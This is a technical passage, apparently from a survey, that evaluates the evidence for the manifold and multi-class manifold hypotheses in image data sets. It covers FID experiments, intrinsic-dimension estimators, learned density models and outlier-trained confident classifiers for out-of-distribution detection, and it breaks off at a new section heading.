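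Both versions used the same amount of computation for training. All the networks had the same architecture and made the same number of passes over their own training images. Each of the ten class generators had a tenth of the images, so together they took as many training steps as the single generator. However, they had ten times as many parameters. To test whether the extra parameters alone would help, Brown and colleagues also trained a set of generators with random labels in place of the class labels.

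They scored the results with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To compute it, one runs real and generated images through a standard image classifier, takes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the feature vectors in each set, and compares them:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated. A lower score is better, and the score is zero when the real and generated means and covariances match. The table gives means and standard errors over three runs.

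| Data set | One generator | One per class | One per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 ± 2.1 | 13.5 ± 0.2 | 23.7 ± 2.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.2 ± 2.4 | 36.8 ± 1.4 | 61.1 ± 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 ± 1.2 | 133.3 ± 0.5 | 154.7 ± 0.5 |
| SVHN | 89.8 ± 12.2 | 83.7 ± 15.2 | 77.6 ± 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 ± 0.7 | 209.9 ± 3.5 | 146.5 ± 3.2 |

On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, splitting by class clearly helped and splitting at random hurt, so the extra parameters do not explain the improvement. On SVHN the random split had the best score, but the other two scores had standard errors of 12 and 15, so the ranking is unreliable. When Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with variational autoencoders (VAEs), a related kind of generator, the class split had the best (lowest) score on SVHN, at 86.4, compared with 93.2 for the single generator and 115.6 for the random split.

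The CIFAR-100 result is harder to interpret, because the class split did much worse than the single generator. Brown and colleagues suspect that 500 images per class are too few to train a generator. That can't be the whole explanation, since splitting the images by random labels leaves each generator with about as few, and that version nearly matched the single generator. They also write that a conditional WAE, one network that receives the class label as an extra input, outperforms the plain WAE on CIFAR-100, but in their table it scores worse, at 206.0 to 145.0 (lower is better). The test is inconclusive for CIFAR-100, mainly because the result changes with the type of generator. With VAEs, the class split did only slightly worse, at 203.3 to 198.4, and it did better, at 189.5 to 204.0, when a second model learned the distribution of the VAE's codes.

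### Disjoint supports or only lower density

The proof concerns supports, whereas FID compares finite samples, and a generator with a connected support can approximate a disconnected one very closely. Suppose half of the data lie between −2 and −1 on a line, the other half lie between 1 and 2, and the generator's input is a standard Gaussian. The generator's output has to cross the gap from −1 to 1, but it can do so over a narrow range of inputs. The Gaussian's density at its centre is about 0.4, so an interval 0.025 wide around the centre contains about 1% of the probability. If the output rises from −1 to 1 within that interval, with a slope of 80, only about 1% of the samples fall in the gap. With a slope of 800, about 0.1% do.

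Suppose the real data also have 0.1% of their probability in the gap. The generator then needs nearly the same slope as before, a small network will fall short in nearly the same way, and the FID will hardly change. Better scores for the class split are therefore at most evidence that density is lower between classes, and cannot show that the supports are disjoint.

Even the weaker conclusion has another possible explanation. Images within a class are more alike than images from different classes, so each generator in the split version has less variation to model. The random groups do not test this explanation, because each group is as varied as the whole data set. A suitable control would divide a connected set into pieces of similar images. For instance, photographs of a mug rotating on a turntable form a closed loop with no gaps. Ten generators, each trained on 36 degrees of the rotation,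 might well outperform a single generator of the same size trained on the whole loop.

Another experiment by Brown and colleagues makes this rival explanation more plausible. They ignored the labels, sorted each data set into ten clusters of similar images, and trained one generator per cluster. Compared with the class split, the FID was better on MNIST (11.4), about the same on Fashion-MNIST (35.3) and slightly worse on CIFAR-10 (139.2). On CIFAR-100 it was 134.3, the best score of any version they tried. So grouping similar images helps whether or not the groups are classes. The multi-class manifold hypothesis requires gaps that follow the labels, and this experiment gives little reason to think the labels matter more than similarity.

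The FIDs of 133 and 147 both come from poor generators, since well-engineered single generators with a connected source reach single-digit FIDs on CIFAR-10. Any gaps in CIFAR-10 are therefore not much of an obstacle to a large enough network. Brown and colleagues describe classes as only an approximation to the connected pieces of the data and suggest that the 1s and 7s in MNIST may belong to the same piece.

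### Differences in dimension between classes

Brown and colleagues' second experiment tested the other half of the union of manifolds hypothesis, that the manifolds differ in dimension. An 8, for example, should take more numbers to describe than a 1, which is little more than a slanted line. They used the MLE to estimate the dimension of each class separately, and the estimates varied widely between classes in every data set except SVHN. They then repeated this on random subsets of 1,000 images per class, or 300 for CIFAR-100. The estimates varied far less between subsets of one class than between classes, again except on SVHN.

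This is good evidence that the differences are not random error, but it doesn't rule out the MLE's known biases, which can differ between classes and stay the same across subsets of one class. Three classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 provide some independent support, since they tended to be less accurate on classes with higher estimates, though the correlation was weak, between −0.24 and −0.27.

Brown and colleagues used generated images to show that a single dimension estimate can be misleading for a mixed data set. They made 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers by varying all 120 inputs of a BigGAN generator, and another 64,000 by varying only one. The MLE estimated the dimension as 22 for the first set, 3 for the second and 5 for the two together. A code length based on the pooled estimate would be far too short for half of the images. On the real data sets, however, giving each class its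 own code length made almost no difference to the FID.

Differences in dimension are no evidence of gaps. A pole standing on a floor is one-dimensional, the floor is two-dimensional, and they touch.

### Measured distances between classes

Another way to look for gaps is to measure how close images of different classes come to each other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) did this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* to find out whether a classifier could be both accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a wrong label. They proved that such a classifier exists if any two possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart and the alterations are no larger than r. They used the L∞ distance, which is the largest difference in any single pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

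For every training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. As a control, they repeated this with random labels. Restricted ImageNet, in the last row, groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.

| Data set | Usual size of alteration | Smallest distance, true labels | Smallest distance, random labels | Mean distance, true labels | Mean distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
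| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.479 | 0.476 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.492 | 0.485 |

For CIFAR-10, this means that any two training images of different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness steps in some pixel. The figures leave out a few images that appeared twice with different labels. SVHN had one, labelled both 1 and 5, and Restricted ImageNet had three, including one labelled both cat and dog. These are probably labelling mistakes, but if both labels were correct, any one of these pairs would refute the strong reading of the hypothesis. Yang and colleagues conclude that real image data sets are separated, apart from a handful of noisy examples.

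That is enough for their purpose, but it does not establish a density gap. Any finite sample has some smallest distance between two groups of points, even if both groups come from the same distribution. No gap can exist between groups chosen at random, yet on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the smallest distance between the randomly labeled groups is still more than twice the usual alteration, so they would count as separated by the same standard. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not determine the supports. Images of different classes may come arbitrarily close but be too rare to appear in the sample.

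A gap must also be wide compared with the spacing of images within a class, and the mean distances are more informative about this than the smallest ones. With random labels, about nine tenths of all CIFAR-10 images count as belonging to another class, so the mean of 0.476 is roughly the distance from an image to its nearest neighbour of any class. With the true labels, the mean is 0.479. On average, then, a CIFAR-10 image is almost as close to an image of another class as it is to its nearest neighbour of any class. Yang and colleagues conclude from the random-label control that the true classes are better separated. This is right for the smallest distances, but the means differ noticeably only on MNIST.

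*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that a data set can meet the separation condition even if some of its images lie closer to an image of another class than to any other image of their own class. Measurements on a network's internal vectors need similar care. According to *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026), none of the usual measures of class separation for these vectors measures overlap between classes.

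The L∞ distance is a poor guide to density because it depends only on the single pixel where two images differ most. Two handwritten digits nearly always have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other, which is why the MNIST means are close to 1. Anyone repeating the measurement on a new data set should also use the Euclidean distance and run the random-label control. If shuffling the labels barely changes the mean distance, the sample shows no gap, though a gap too narrow to detect could still exist.

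### The narrowest gap that a sample can reveal

Wang (2024), in *On Linear Separation Capacity of Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, worked out how narrow that is. Suppose one has n unlabelled images on d-dimensional surfaces and joins every two images that are less than r apart. If the surfaces are separate, the images should fall into separate networks of joined points. For this to work, r must be smaller than the gap, or links will cross it. But r must also be large enough to bridge the holes that occur by chance within a single surface, or the surface itself will fall apart. The size of these holes is of the order of

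$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/d}$$

Wang proved that a standard clustering method based on such links separates the surfaces when the gap is much wider than this width. He also proved that when the gap is a small enough fraction of that width, no method can reliably distinguish two surfaces from one in every case.

For 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and d = 20, the formula gives 0.66 times the side of the cube that the data fill. Two random points in a 20-dimensional cube of side 1 are about 1.8 apart on average, so the gap would have to be more than a third as wide as the typical distance between images. Collecting a hundred times as many images only lowers the figure to 0.53. The dimension matters far more. With 50,000 images, the formula gives 0.43 for d = 10 and 0.81 for d = 40. Since neighbour-based estimates of d tend to be too low, the true limit for photographs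 may be higher than the usual estimates suggest.

These figures leave out constants that are not negligible. Wang's proof compares data that fill a cube with data that fill the same cube except for an empty shell around a tiny region of data somewhere inside it. With d = 20, cutting each side of the cube in half produces 1,048,576 smaller cubes. With only 50,000 images, at least 95% of these are empty in either case, so nobody could tell which of them, if any, contains the shell. The shell in this example is 0.17 wide. The proof's general guarantee covers gaps only up to a sixth of the formula's value, or 0.11 here, so it leaves open whether gaps between 0.11 and 0.66 can be detected.

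An island that contains almost no images is also much harder to find than a class with a tenth of the data. A designer usually has labels, which Wang's argument does not use, so they can examine the space between two known classes instead of searching everywhere. Even with labels, though, finding no images in a region is informative only if one would expect to find some there, and in 20 dimensions 50,000 images leave most regions empty whether or not the density is low.

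Data augmentation can lower the limit. If flipping, rotating or cropping an image never changes its class, each image stands for a whole family of images. Wang shows that d in the formula can then be replaced by the number of dimensions that augmentation leaves unchanged. If augmentation accounts for 8 of the 20 dimensions, the limit falls from 0.66 to 0.50. The assumption that the class never changes fails for a 6 turned upside down, which becomes a 9.

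### Images that belong to two classes or to none

All the evidence so far is about whether gaps are visible. One can also look for images that lie where a gap should be. The relevant quantity is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. For two classes it is

$$\mathrm{Err}^*=\mathbb{E}\left[\min\{\eta(x),\,1-\eta(x)\}\right]$$

where η(x) is the probability that image x belongs to the first class. If the supports are disjoint and the labels are correct, η is always 0 or 1 and the Bayes error is zero. An image that could equally well belong to either class contributes 0.5.

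One can estimate η from how people label the same image. CIFAR-10H contains 47 to 63 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If 40 of 50 people call a picture an animal, one can take η to be 0.8. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, used this method for animals against everything else. Their estimated Bayes error was well above 0.05%, the test error of a Vision Transformer. Since no classifier can do better than the Bayes error in the long run, human disagreement must overstate the overlap. The small number of labels per image can't explain this, because Ushio and colleagues prove that it can only make the estimate too low on average.

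Their explanation is that people saw the pictures only after they had been shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the original labels came from web searches for the full-size pictures. Much of what looks ambiguous to a person at that size is still distinguishable from the pixels. This gives the multi-class hypothesis limited support. Animals and vehicles are the easiest classes in CIFAR-10 to tell apart, and cats and dogs would be a stricter test. A low Bayes error also doesn't imply a low-density gap, because two classes can meet along a boundary without overlapping.

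The evidence from ImageNet is much less favourable. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators marked every object from the 1,000 classes that stands out at first sight in each of the 50,000 validation images. They found that 33.3% of the images show more than one class and 3.8% show none. The original label is wrong for about 12%, including the images that show none. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports similar figures for 625 of the classes, with about 40% of images showing more than one class and 5% showing none.

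The share of multi-label images depends on how thoroughly annotators check each image. Earlier estimates ranged from 11.0% to 21.6%, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to having begun by labelling every visible object. Even 11% is too many to treat as rare exceptions. Most of these images contain several objects. One shows a computer mouse on a desk with a keyboard and a mobile phone. The original label usually depends on the search term that found the image, so this one could have been labelled as a mouse or as a desk, and it lies in the support of both classes. Cropping can remove this kind of overlap, and Volkov and colleagues produced 38,628 crops, each with exactly one marked object.

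Cropping does not help when one object has two correct labels. A woollen cardigan, for example, is both "cardigan" and "wool". The classes "laptop" and "notebook computer" mean the same thing, so their manifolds coincide. A detector trained on artificial outliers placed between those two classes would learn to reject ordinary pictures of laptops.

It is harder to judge whether gaps separate fine-grained classes. ImageNet has separate classes for the Saharan horned viper and the sidewinder, two desert snakes that look nearly identical to non-experts. The annotators identified the snake in one such picture by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, where sidewinders live and horned vipers do not. The photograph may contain enough detail for a specialist to name the species, in which case the two classes lie on distinct surfaces that are very close together. Whether the surfaces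 are distinct hardly matters for a detector, because such a narrow gap would not help it recognise an unfamiliar snake.

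## Testing whether images of one class form a manifold

Even if each class had its own region of image space, the images in that region might not form a manifold. The union of manifolds hypothesis, which Brown and colleagues tested, allows the dimension to differ between connected pieces of the data but requires it to be constant within each piece. Wang and Wang (2024), in *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that the dimension also varies within a piece, and even among images of a single class. If they are right, a detector that uses one dimension d per class will have the wrong value for many images, even if d is an accurate average for the class.

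### An indicator of varying dimension

To estimate the dimension at an image x, the MLE inverts the average of k − 1 logarithms of distance ratios. Call this average m_k(x). It varies from image to image by chance even on a perfect manifold, so Wang and Wang compare its actual variance with the variance that chance would produce:

$$I_k=\frac{(k-1)\,\mathrm{Var}(m_k)}{\left(\mathrm{E}[m_k]\right)^2}$$

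On an evenly sampled, nearly flat surface of dimension d, the logarithms behave like independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1/d and variance 1/d². The average of k − 1 such draws has mean 1/d and variance 1/((k − 1)d²). Substituting these values into the formula gives I_k = 1 for every d.

If d differs between images, the variance of 1/d adds to the chance variance. Let c be the standard deviation of 1/d divided by its mean. As long as each neighbourhood lies within a part of constant dimension, the formula becomes

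$$I_k = 1 + k\,c^2$$

The factor k makes the indicator very sensitive to variation in 1/d. At k = 100, a 10% spread in 1/d raises the indicator from 1 to 2, and a 20% spread raises it to 5. A value well above 1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the dimension changes drastically.

### Images of a rectangle and a disk

Wang and Wang first tried the indicator on images whose geometry they controlled. They drew a rectangle and a disk of the same shade on a 16-by-16-pixel canvas. One random number sets the rectangle's size and position, and another sets the disk's. The set of images has at most two dimensions, and it is connected because the picture changes continuously with both numbers.

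When the disk covers the rectangle, moving the rectangle slightly does not change the image. Only the disk's number still affects it, so these images fall on a curve. Wang and Wang projected 50,000 images of the disk and rectangle onto a plane and saw two-dimensional sheets with dense curves running through them. They counted an image as lying on a curve if its local dimension estimate was below 1.5, and found that 27% of the images did. The indicator was 3.55 at k = 20, 8.55 at k = 50 and 17.25 at k = 100.

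Varying dimension explains most but not all of this. The formula above gives an I_100 of about 13 for a mixture of 27% one-dimensional and 73% two-dimensional images, and no mixture of one and two dimensions can exceed 13.5. The remainder probably comes from uneven density or from neighbourhoods that include both a curve and part of a sheet. The formula fits better on a second set, in which Wang and Wang overlaid a 2 and a 4 from MNIST at random sizes. In that set, 16.8% of the images were one-dimensional, so the formula predicts an I_100 of 11.2, and they measured 11.4.

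### Why the dimension might vary in photographs

Photographs can gain or lose a dimension in many ways. An object can be hidden behind another or be partly outside the frame. Some features are optional, so a portrait with a beard can vary in ways that a clean-shaven one cannot. Lighting can hide details in shadow. A distant school bus may cover too few pixels to show its details. A dimension can also be nearly lost, as when the sun has almost set and a change in its radius barely alters the visible tip.

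Wang and Wang imitated these causes one at a time. Their baseline was 5,000 images in which the same 2 moves across the top half and the same 4 moves across the bottom half, with both digits staying within the picture.

| Change to the baseline | Cause it imitates | I_10 | I_20 | I_50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.26 |
| A block moving with the 2 can hide all of the 4 | Hidden object | 2.33 | 4.57 | 21.2 |
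| A narrower block can hide part of the 4 | Partly hidden object | 1.12 | 1.54 | 5.26 |
| The 2 can slide out of the picture | Object outside the frame | 1.94 | 2.97 | 5.59 |
| A line of random brightness appears in half the images | Optional object | 1.50 | 1.67 | 2.34 |
| Light falls off across the picture by a random amount | Lighting | 1.16 | 1.46 | 3.04 |
| The image shrinks by a random factor of up to four | Low resolution | 1.57 | 2.11 | 3.44 |

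Every change raised the indicator. However, the baseline, which contains none of the causes, also drifts away from 1 as k grows. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) reports that a larger neighbourhood mixes curvature, density gradients and boundary effects into such estimates. The baseline certainly has boundaries, because each digit stops at the edges of the picture.

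### Results on real classes, and other explanations for them

Wang and Wang then computed the indicator for each class of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for 100 randomly chosen classes of ImageNet. It was above 1 for every class at k = 20, 50 and 100. The MNIST classes deviated less from 1 than those of SVHN, CIFAR and ImageNet, which fits the proposed causes, since the way people write a digit varies less than the way they dress. As controls, they used random points on ellipsoids (stretched spheres) of several dimensions, with as many points as the real classes had images. The indicator stayed close to 1 for these controls.

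Those controls make it unlikely that sparse sampling alone explains the result. On a sphere every point has the same surroundings, so a small sample biases every local estimate by about the same factor, and that factor cancels in I_k. But the controls do not rule out uneven density. In theory uneven density should not matter, because the pointwise dimension, which Schulte and Rügamer identify as the quantity these estimators target, is a limit as the neighbourhood shrinks to nothing:

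$$d(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log P(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

Here P(B(x,r)) is the probability that a sampled point lies within distance r of x. A smooth change in density has no effect as r goes to zero, but neighbourhoods in real data have a finite size. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) explains that assuming constant density becomes less safe as the number of neighbours k grows, mainly where the density changes quickly.

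The effect can be large. Suppose a class lies on a ten-dimensional manifold, and a tenth of its images come in groups of eleven close variants, such as frames from the same video. Each of these images has ten neighbours at about a tenth of the usual distance. At k = 100, these neighbours raise the image's average logarithm from 0.10 to about 0.33, so its estimated dimension falls from 10 to about 3, even though the manifold has ten dimensions everywhere. I_100 for the whole class rises above 30.

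Sparse sampling makes this worse because it widens neighbourhoods. Wang and Wang's proof requires k to be much smaller than the number of images, but they had only 500 images per class for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet, so 100 neighbours make up a fifth of a CIFAR-100 class and a tenth of an ImageNet class. Their results at k = 20 are therefore more convincing.

Two other tests look for places where data stop resembling a manifold. *HADES* (Lim, Oberhauser and Nanda, 2023) projects each neighbourhood onto its main directions and tests whether the points fill a disk evenly. On a manifold, the resulting p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, while a branch or crossing produces many values near 0. Some of the images it flagged looked anomalous. But points with uneven density also fail the test, so this method has the same weakness. *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple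 Scales* (2022) scores how far each neighbourhood departs from flat space. The scores had two peaks on MNIST and one on Fashion-MNIST, which suggests that the kind of departure varies between data sets.

A fairer control for I_k would have a known dimension and a realistic, uneven density. The pictures of basenjis that Pope and colleagues generated from ten free numbers would work, because their dimension is probably close to ten almost everywhere. If these images also gave an I_100 far above 1, the values for real classes would be little evidence that their dimension varies. Wang and Wang have shown that dimension varies among images of simple scenes, and have made it plausible, but not certain, that it also varies within real classes.

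### The CW complex hypothesis

Wang and Wang propose that image data lie near CW complexes. A CW complex is a shape made of pieces, called cells, of various dimensions, where the boundary of each cell consists of cells of lower dimension. For example, a filled square has one two-dimensional cell, four edges and four corners. A line attached to a sphere is also a CW complex, but Jones and Lanners cite it as a shape that cannot be a manifold, because its dimension changes where the line meets the sphere.

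Under this hypothesis, the data can also concentrate on the lower-dimensional cells, as the images of the hidden rectangle do. Detection is difficult where cells of different dimensions meet, because the number of tangent directions changes there. A direction that leads away from the data at one image may lead to other in-distribution images from a neighbouring one.

The hypothesis is much harder to refute than the ones it replaces because so many shapes satisfy it. Wang and Wang prove that any neural network built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, turns a smooth distribution into one of this form. Such a network is linear on each of finitely many regions and maps each region to a flat cell. Their proof shows that generators can represent data of this kind, but it isn't evidence that photographs have this form.

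They also tested whether a diffusion model learns such data well. They trained it on four-digit images, 5,000 in which only one digit varied and 5,000 in which all four did. The model generated the simpler kind 55.84% of the time, although it made up only half of the training data. The generated images were sorted by a classifier that made no errors on held-out images of either kind. A detector based on such a model could therefore underestimate the probability of the more variable images.

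In *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis*, Medina, Ness and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that lets pieces of different dimension intersect, but they tried it only on a sphere with a line and on a laser scan of the Golden Gate Bridge. In *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning*, Martinez (2026) gave a method based on generative models that recovers the number of pieces and their dimensions as the sample grows.

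### Learning the density of photographs directly

One can also study local dimension without counting neighbours. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to estimate the log density at any image and examined the density around individual photographs, in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*. They used ImageNet64, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and converted it to grayscale for most of the analysis, so D is 4,096.

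The network takes a noisy image y and the variance t of its noise, and returns one number, the energy U(y,t). This should equal minus the log density of noisy images at y. In training, one adds noise to a photograph x to get y, and computes how U changes with the image and with the noise level. The correct slopes are

$$\nabla_y U=\mathrm{E}\left[\frac{y-x}{t}\,\Big|\,y\right],\qquad \partial_t U=\mathrm{E}\left[\frac{D}{2t}-\frac{\lVert y-x\rVert^2}{2t^2}\,\Big|\,y\right]$$

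where the averages run over all the photographs that could have produced y. Training reduces the squared error in both slopes, at noise variances from 10⁻⁹ to 10³ on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

An ordinary diffusion model learns the first slope. If two groups of images, such as two classes, have nothing between them, this slope alone leaves their relative density undetermined, because there are no training images there from which to learn how the density changes. Enough noise merges the groups, and the second slope links the noise levels, so one can compare the groups by following the energy from one group up to a high noise level and back down to the other. In a test on two overlaid Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, the two slopes together recovered the known density, but the first alone did not. At the highest noise level the distribution is almost exactly a Gaussian of known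 average energy, which fixes the one remaining constant.

To check that the densities did not depend on the particular training images, Guth and colleagues split the data into two halves and trained a separate model on each. With 10 or 100 training images, the two models assigned very different densities to the same image. With 100,000 images each, their densities nearly matched for every image. This rules out memorisation as the source of the values, but Guth and colleagues acknowledge that two networks of the same design could still share an error.

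Later work partly addresses that concern. In *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences*, Yu, OuYang and colleagues (2026) built a known density from 100 MNIST digits with a little noise around each. Guth and colleagues' method recovered it most accurately among the methods that had no access to the true slopes. On colour ImageNet64, Yu and colleagues' own model fitted better, scoring 2.94 bits per dimension against 3.36 for Guth and colleagues' (lower is better). Yu and colleagues say their highest- and lowest-density images are consistent with Guth and colleagues' results, but they describe sharper images at the highest densities and blurrier ones at the lowest, whereas Guth and colleagues found blank backgrounds at the highest and dense texture at the lowest.

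### Density and frequency

Across the 50,000 ImageNet64 test images, the estimated density varied by a factor of about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰. The highest-density images show a small object on a blank, often white background, while the lowest-density images are full of fine texture. Guth and colleagues found similarly skewed distributions on CelebA and CIFAR-10.

The probability of a set of images is its density multiplied by its volume, and volumes differ enormously in 4,096 dimensions. Low-density images can therefore turn up in a data set of this size if they occupy a large enough volume. If two kinds of image are equally common but one occupies a region half as wide in every direction, that kind has a density higher by a factor of 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10¹²³³. Textured images have a low density because there are so many different ones. The same effect can give an unfamiliar but simple image a higher likelihood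 score than familiar ones.

Guth and colleagues also use the average density to estimate that photographs fill about 10⁻⁴⁶⁷⁰ of the space of all images. This sparseness alone does not imply low dimension.

### Dimension at a given noise scale

To measure the dimension around a photograph x, Guth and colleagues add noise of variance t, remove as much of it as possible, and see how much error remains:

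$$d_{\mathrm{eff}}(x,t)=\frac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{E}\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}(y)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here x̂(y) is the best estimate of the clean image from the noisy one. For the mug on the turntable, faint noise adds an expected squared error of t in each of 784 directions. A perfect denoiser removes the error in the 782 normal directions but not in the two tangent directions, where the noise looks like a slight turn or a change in brightness. The remaining error is 2t, so the effective dimension is 2. Guth and colleagues prove that this definition is equivalent to one based on how fast the log density falls as noise increases, the same slope FLIPD uses.

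The dimension depends on the scale t. A thin ribbon is two-dimensional up close, but it resembles a line at scales larger than its width and a point at scales larger than its length. The dimension can also rise with scale. For example, a long curve that winds back and forth can seem to fill a sheet when seen from a distance.

For noise variances from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻², the effective dimensions of different photographs covered almost the entire range from 0 to 4,096. Images with blank backgrounds had low dimensions even at small noise variances, while densely textured ones had nearly the full 4,096 even at fairly large variances. Noise with a variance of 10⁻² has a standard deviation of 10% of the brightness range, so the differences in dimension involve visible detail too.

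Stored images have only 256 brightness levels, and this rounding limits what the results can show about photographs at variances below about 10⁻⁵. An imperfect denoiser also adds error, which makes the effective dimension an upper bound, so the low values are more reliable than the high ones. The model also cannot be used to test the strict manifold hypothesis, because it assigns a positive density to every image, which forces the dimension up to 4,096 as the noise approaches zero.

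These results seem to conflict with Pope and colleagues' estimate of about 43 for ImageNet. Part of the difference arises because neighbour-based methods underestimate dimension, and part is probably due to scale. Even the nearest neighbour of an ImageNet photograph usually shows a different scene, so these methods measure the data only at a very coarse scale. Guth and colleagues find large differences in dimension without relying on neighbours, which makes Wang and Wang's conclusion more believable. Guth and colleagues did not analyse classes separately, but a class such as a dog breed will include dogs both on snow and in long grass, so dimension probably varies within classes too.

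### A path between any two images

Guth and colleagues also changed the brightness and contrast of photographs and recorded the density. Brightness made little difference, but lowering the contrast raised the density. One can therefore fade any photograph to a uniform gray, then bring up any other photograph from that gray, without passing through a region of low density. They describe the distribution as star-shaped, with the uniform image at the centre.

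Taken literally, this contradicts the weak reading of the multi-class manifold hypothesis. The definition that Pavlidis and colleagues use requires a density level at which no connected high-density region contains two classes. But if the density along the gray path never falls below that of the starting or final image, then any high-density region that includes a cat image and a dog image also contains a path between them.

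Images along the path can still be rare. Halving the contrast of a set of photographs shrinks the volume they occupy by a factor of 10¹²³³. Even if the faded versions were a million times rarer than the originals, their density would be 10¹²²⁷ times higher. Hardly anyone keeps photographs that have faded almost to gray, so there can still be a gap in the sense of a region where images are rare. A detector that thresholds density would accept the faded images, but one that responds to rarity should reject them.

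The energy model cannot establish how rare near-constant images are. Guth and colleagues report that their two models, each trained on half the data, differ by about 0.1 decibels per dimension, which amounts to a factor of 10⁴¹ in the density of a whole image. They also warn that training does not control the energy outside the support of the data, where near-constant images may well lie.

The straight line between two photographs is a better place to look for a gap, because it passes through blends of the two instead of through gray. The paper's main text states that probability typically increases along this line and concludes that the support is not convex, but that conclusion would follow from a decrease. The appendix resolves this by separating images by density. Between images of medium or high density, the density drops sharply even when the blend contains only a little of the second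 image, since two superimposed photographs do not look like a photograph. Between images of low density, it rises slightly, because a blend of two textures is another texture with less contrast.

Most of the straight lines cross a region of low density, as the multi-class hypothesis would predict. But Guth and colleagues tried only a handful of pairs and did not compare classes. Two superimposed cats look no more natural than a cat superimposed on a dog, so the density probably drops within classes too, and the drop gives no reason to think that regions of low density separate the classes.

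### Where low dimension still holds

The manifold hypothesis holds best for images with large plain areas, at noise levels well above one brightness step. Most directions around such an image are normal to the manifold, so a small random change moves it away from the data. A densely textured image at the same scale can change in almost any direction and still be a plausible photograph. Almost all directions around it are therefore tangent, which leaves few normal directions for a method that needs them.

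A designer can use any diffusion model trained on similar images to find out which case applies. The designer adds noise to a few hundred held-out images from each class, with a variance matched to the size of the changes the detector must pick up, then denoises the images and divides the squared error by the variance. If the results within a class range from a few dozen to most of D, no single value of d will suit that class. If they are all far below D, the weak reading holds for those images at that scale, even if the data have joints and branches that rule out a true manifold.

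## Training a detector on outliers generated from the two hypotheses

A classifier can learn to reject unfamiliar images if its training data include some. A designer who has none can generate them, and the two hypotheses suggest placing them just off the surface of each class and just past the edge of the part of it that the class fills. Vernekar and colleagues built their detector this way to replace an earlier method in which a generator had to find the edge of the data by itself.

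### The GAN-based confident classifier

The earlier method comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They trained a classifier to label real images as usual, but to spread its confidence evenly over all the classes on generated outliers. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[-\log P(y\mid x)\right]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(U\,\Vert\,P(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

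The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, U is the uniform distribution over the classes, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the classifier's output is from U, and β sets the term's weight. After training, the detector uses low confidence as a sign that an image is out-of-distribution.

The outliers come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. An ordinary generator is trained only to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. Lee and colleagues also trained it to make images for which the classifier gives every class a similar probability. The two objectives should balance at the edge of the data, so the generated images should lie there.

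They aimed to generate outliers at the edge of the data because of an experiment with points in a plane. When 100 outliers were scattered over a square 100 units wide, the classifier remained overconfident around the two classes. When the same number were scattered over a square 40 units wide, it was confident only on the classes themselves. The full method cut the FPR95 for pictures of scenes from 86.0% to 60.9% with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, and from 53.7% to 1.1% with SVHN.

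*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) explains why such a classifier can still be confident far from the data. Some of the regions on which a ReLU network is linear extend to infinity, and along a ray in such a region, each class's score changes at a constant rate. If there are two classes and the gap between their scores starts at zero and grows by 0.2 per unit of distance, it reaches 10 after 50 units, which softmax converts to a confidence of 99.995%. Training on outliers near the data does not equalise the rates. Pixel values are bounded, so images cannot be arbitrarily far from the data, but Vernekar and colleagues also found areas of false confidence inside a bounded square.

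They recommended adding an output class for outliers instead, since that class can have the highest score in the distant regions. In the same square, the classifier with the extra class assigned distant points to it, though they had no proof that training always leads to this result.

Lee and colleagues had shown that the GAN covers the edge of the data, but they used a classifier already trained on outliers from around the data. Without that training, the generated points covered only part of the edge, even in two dimensions.

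### Generating outliers from a learned surface

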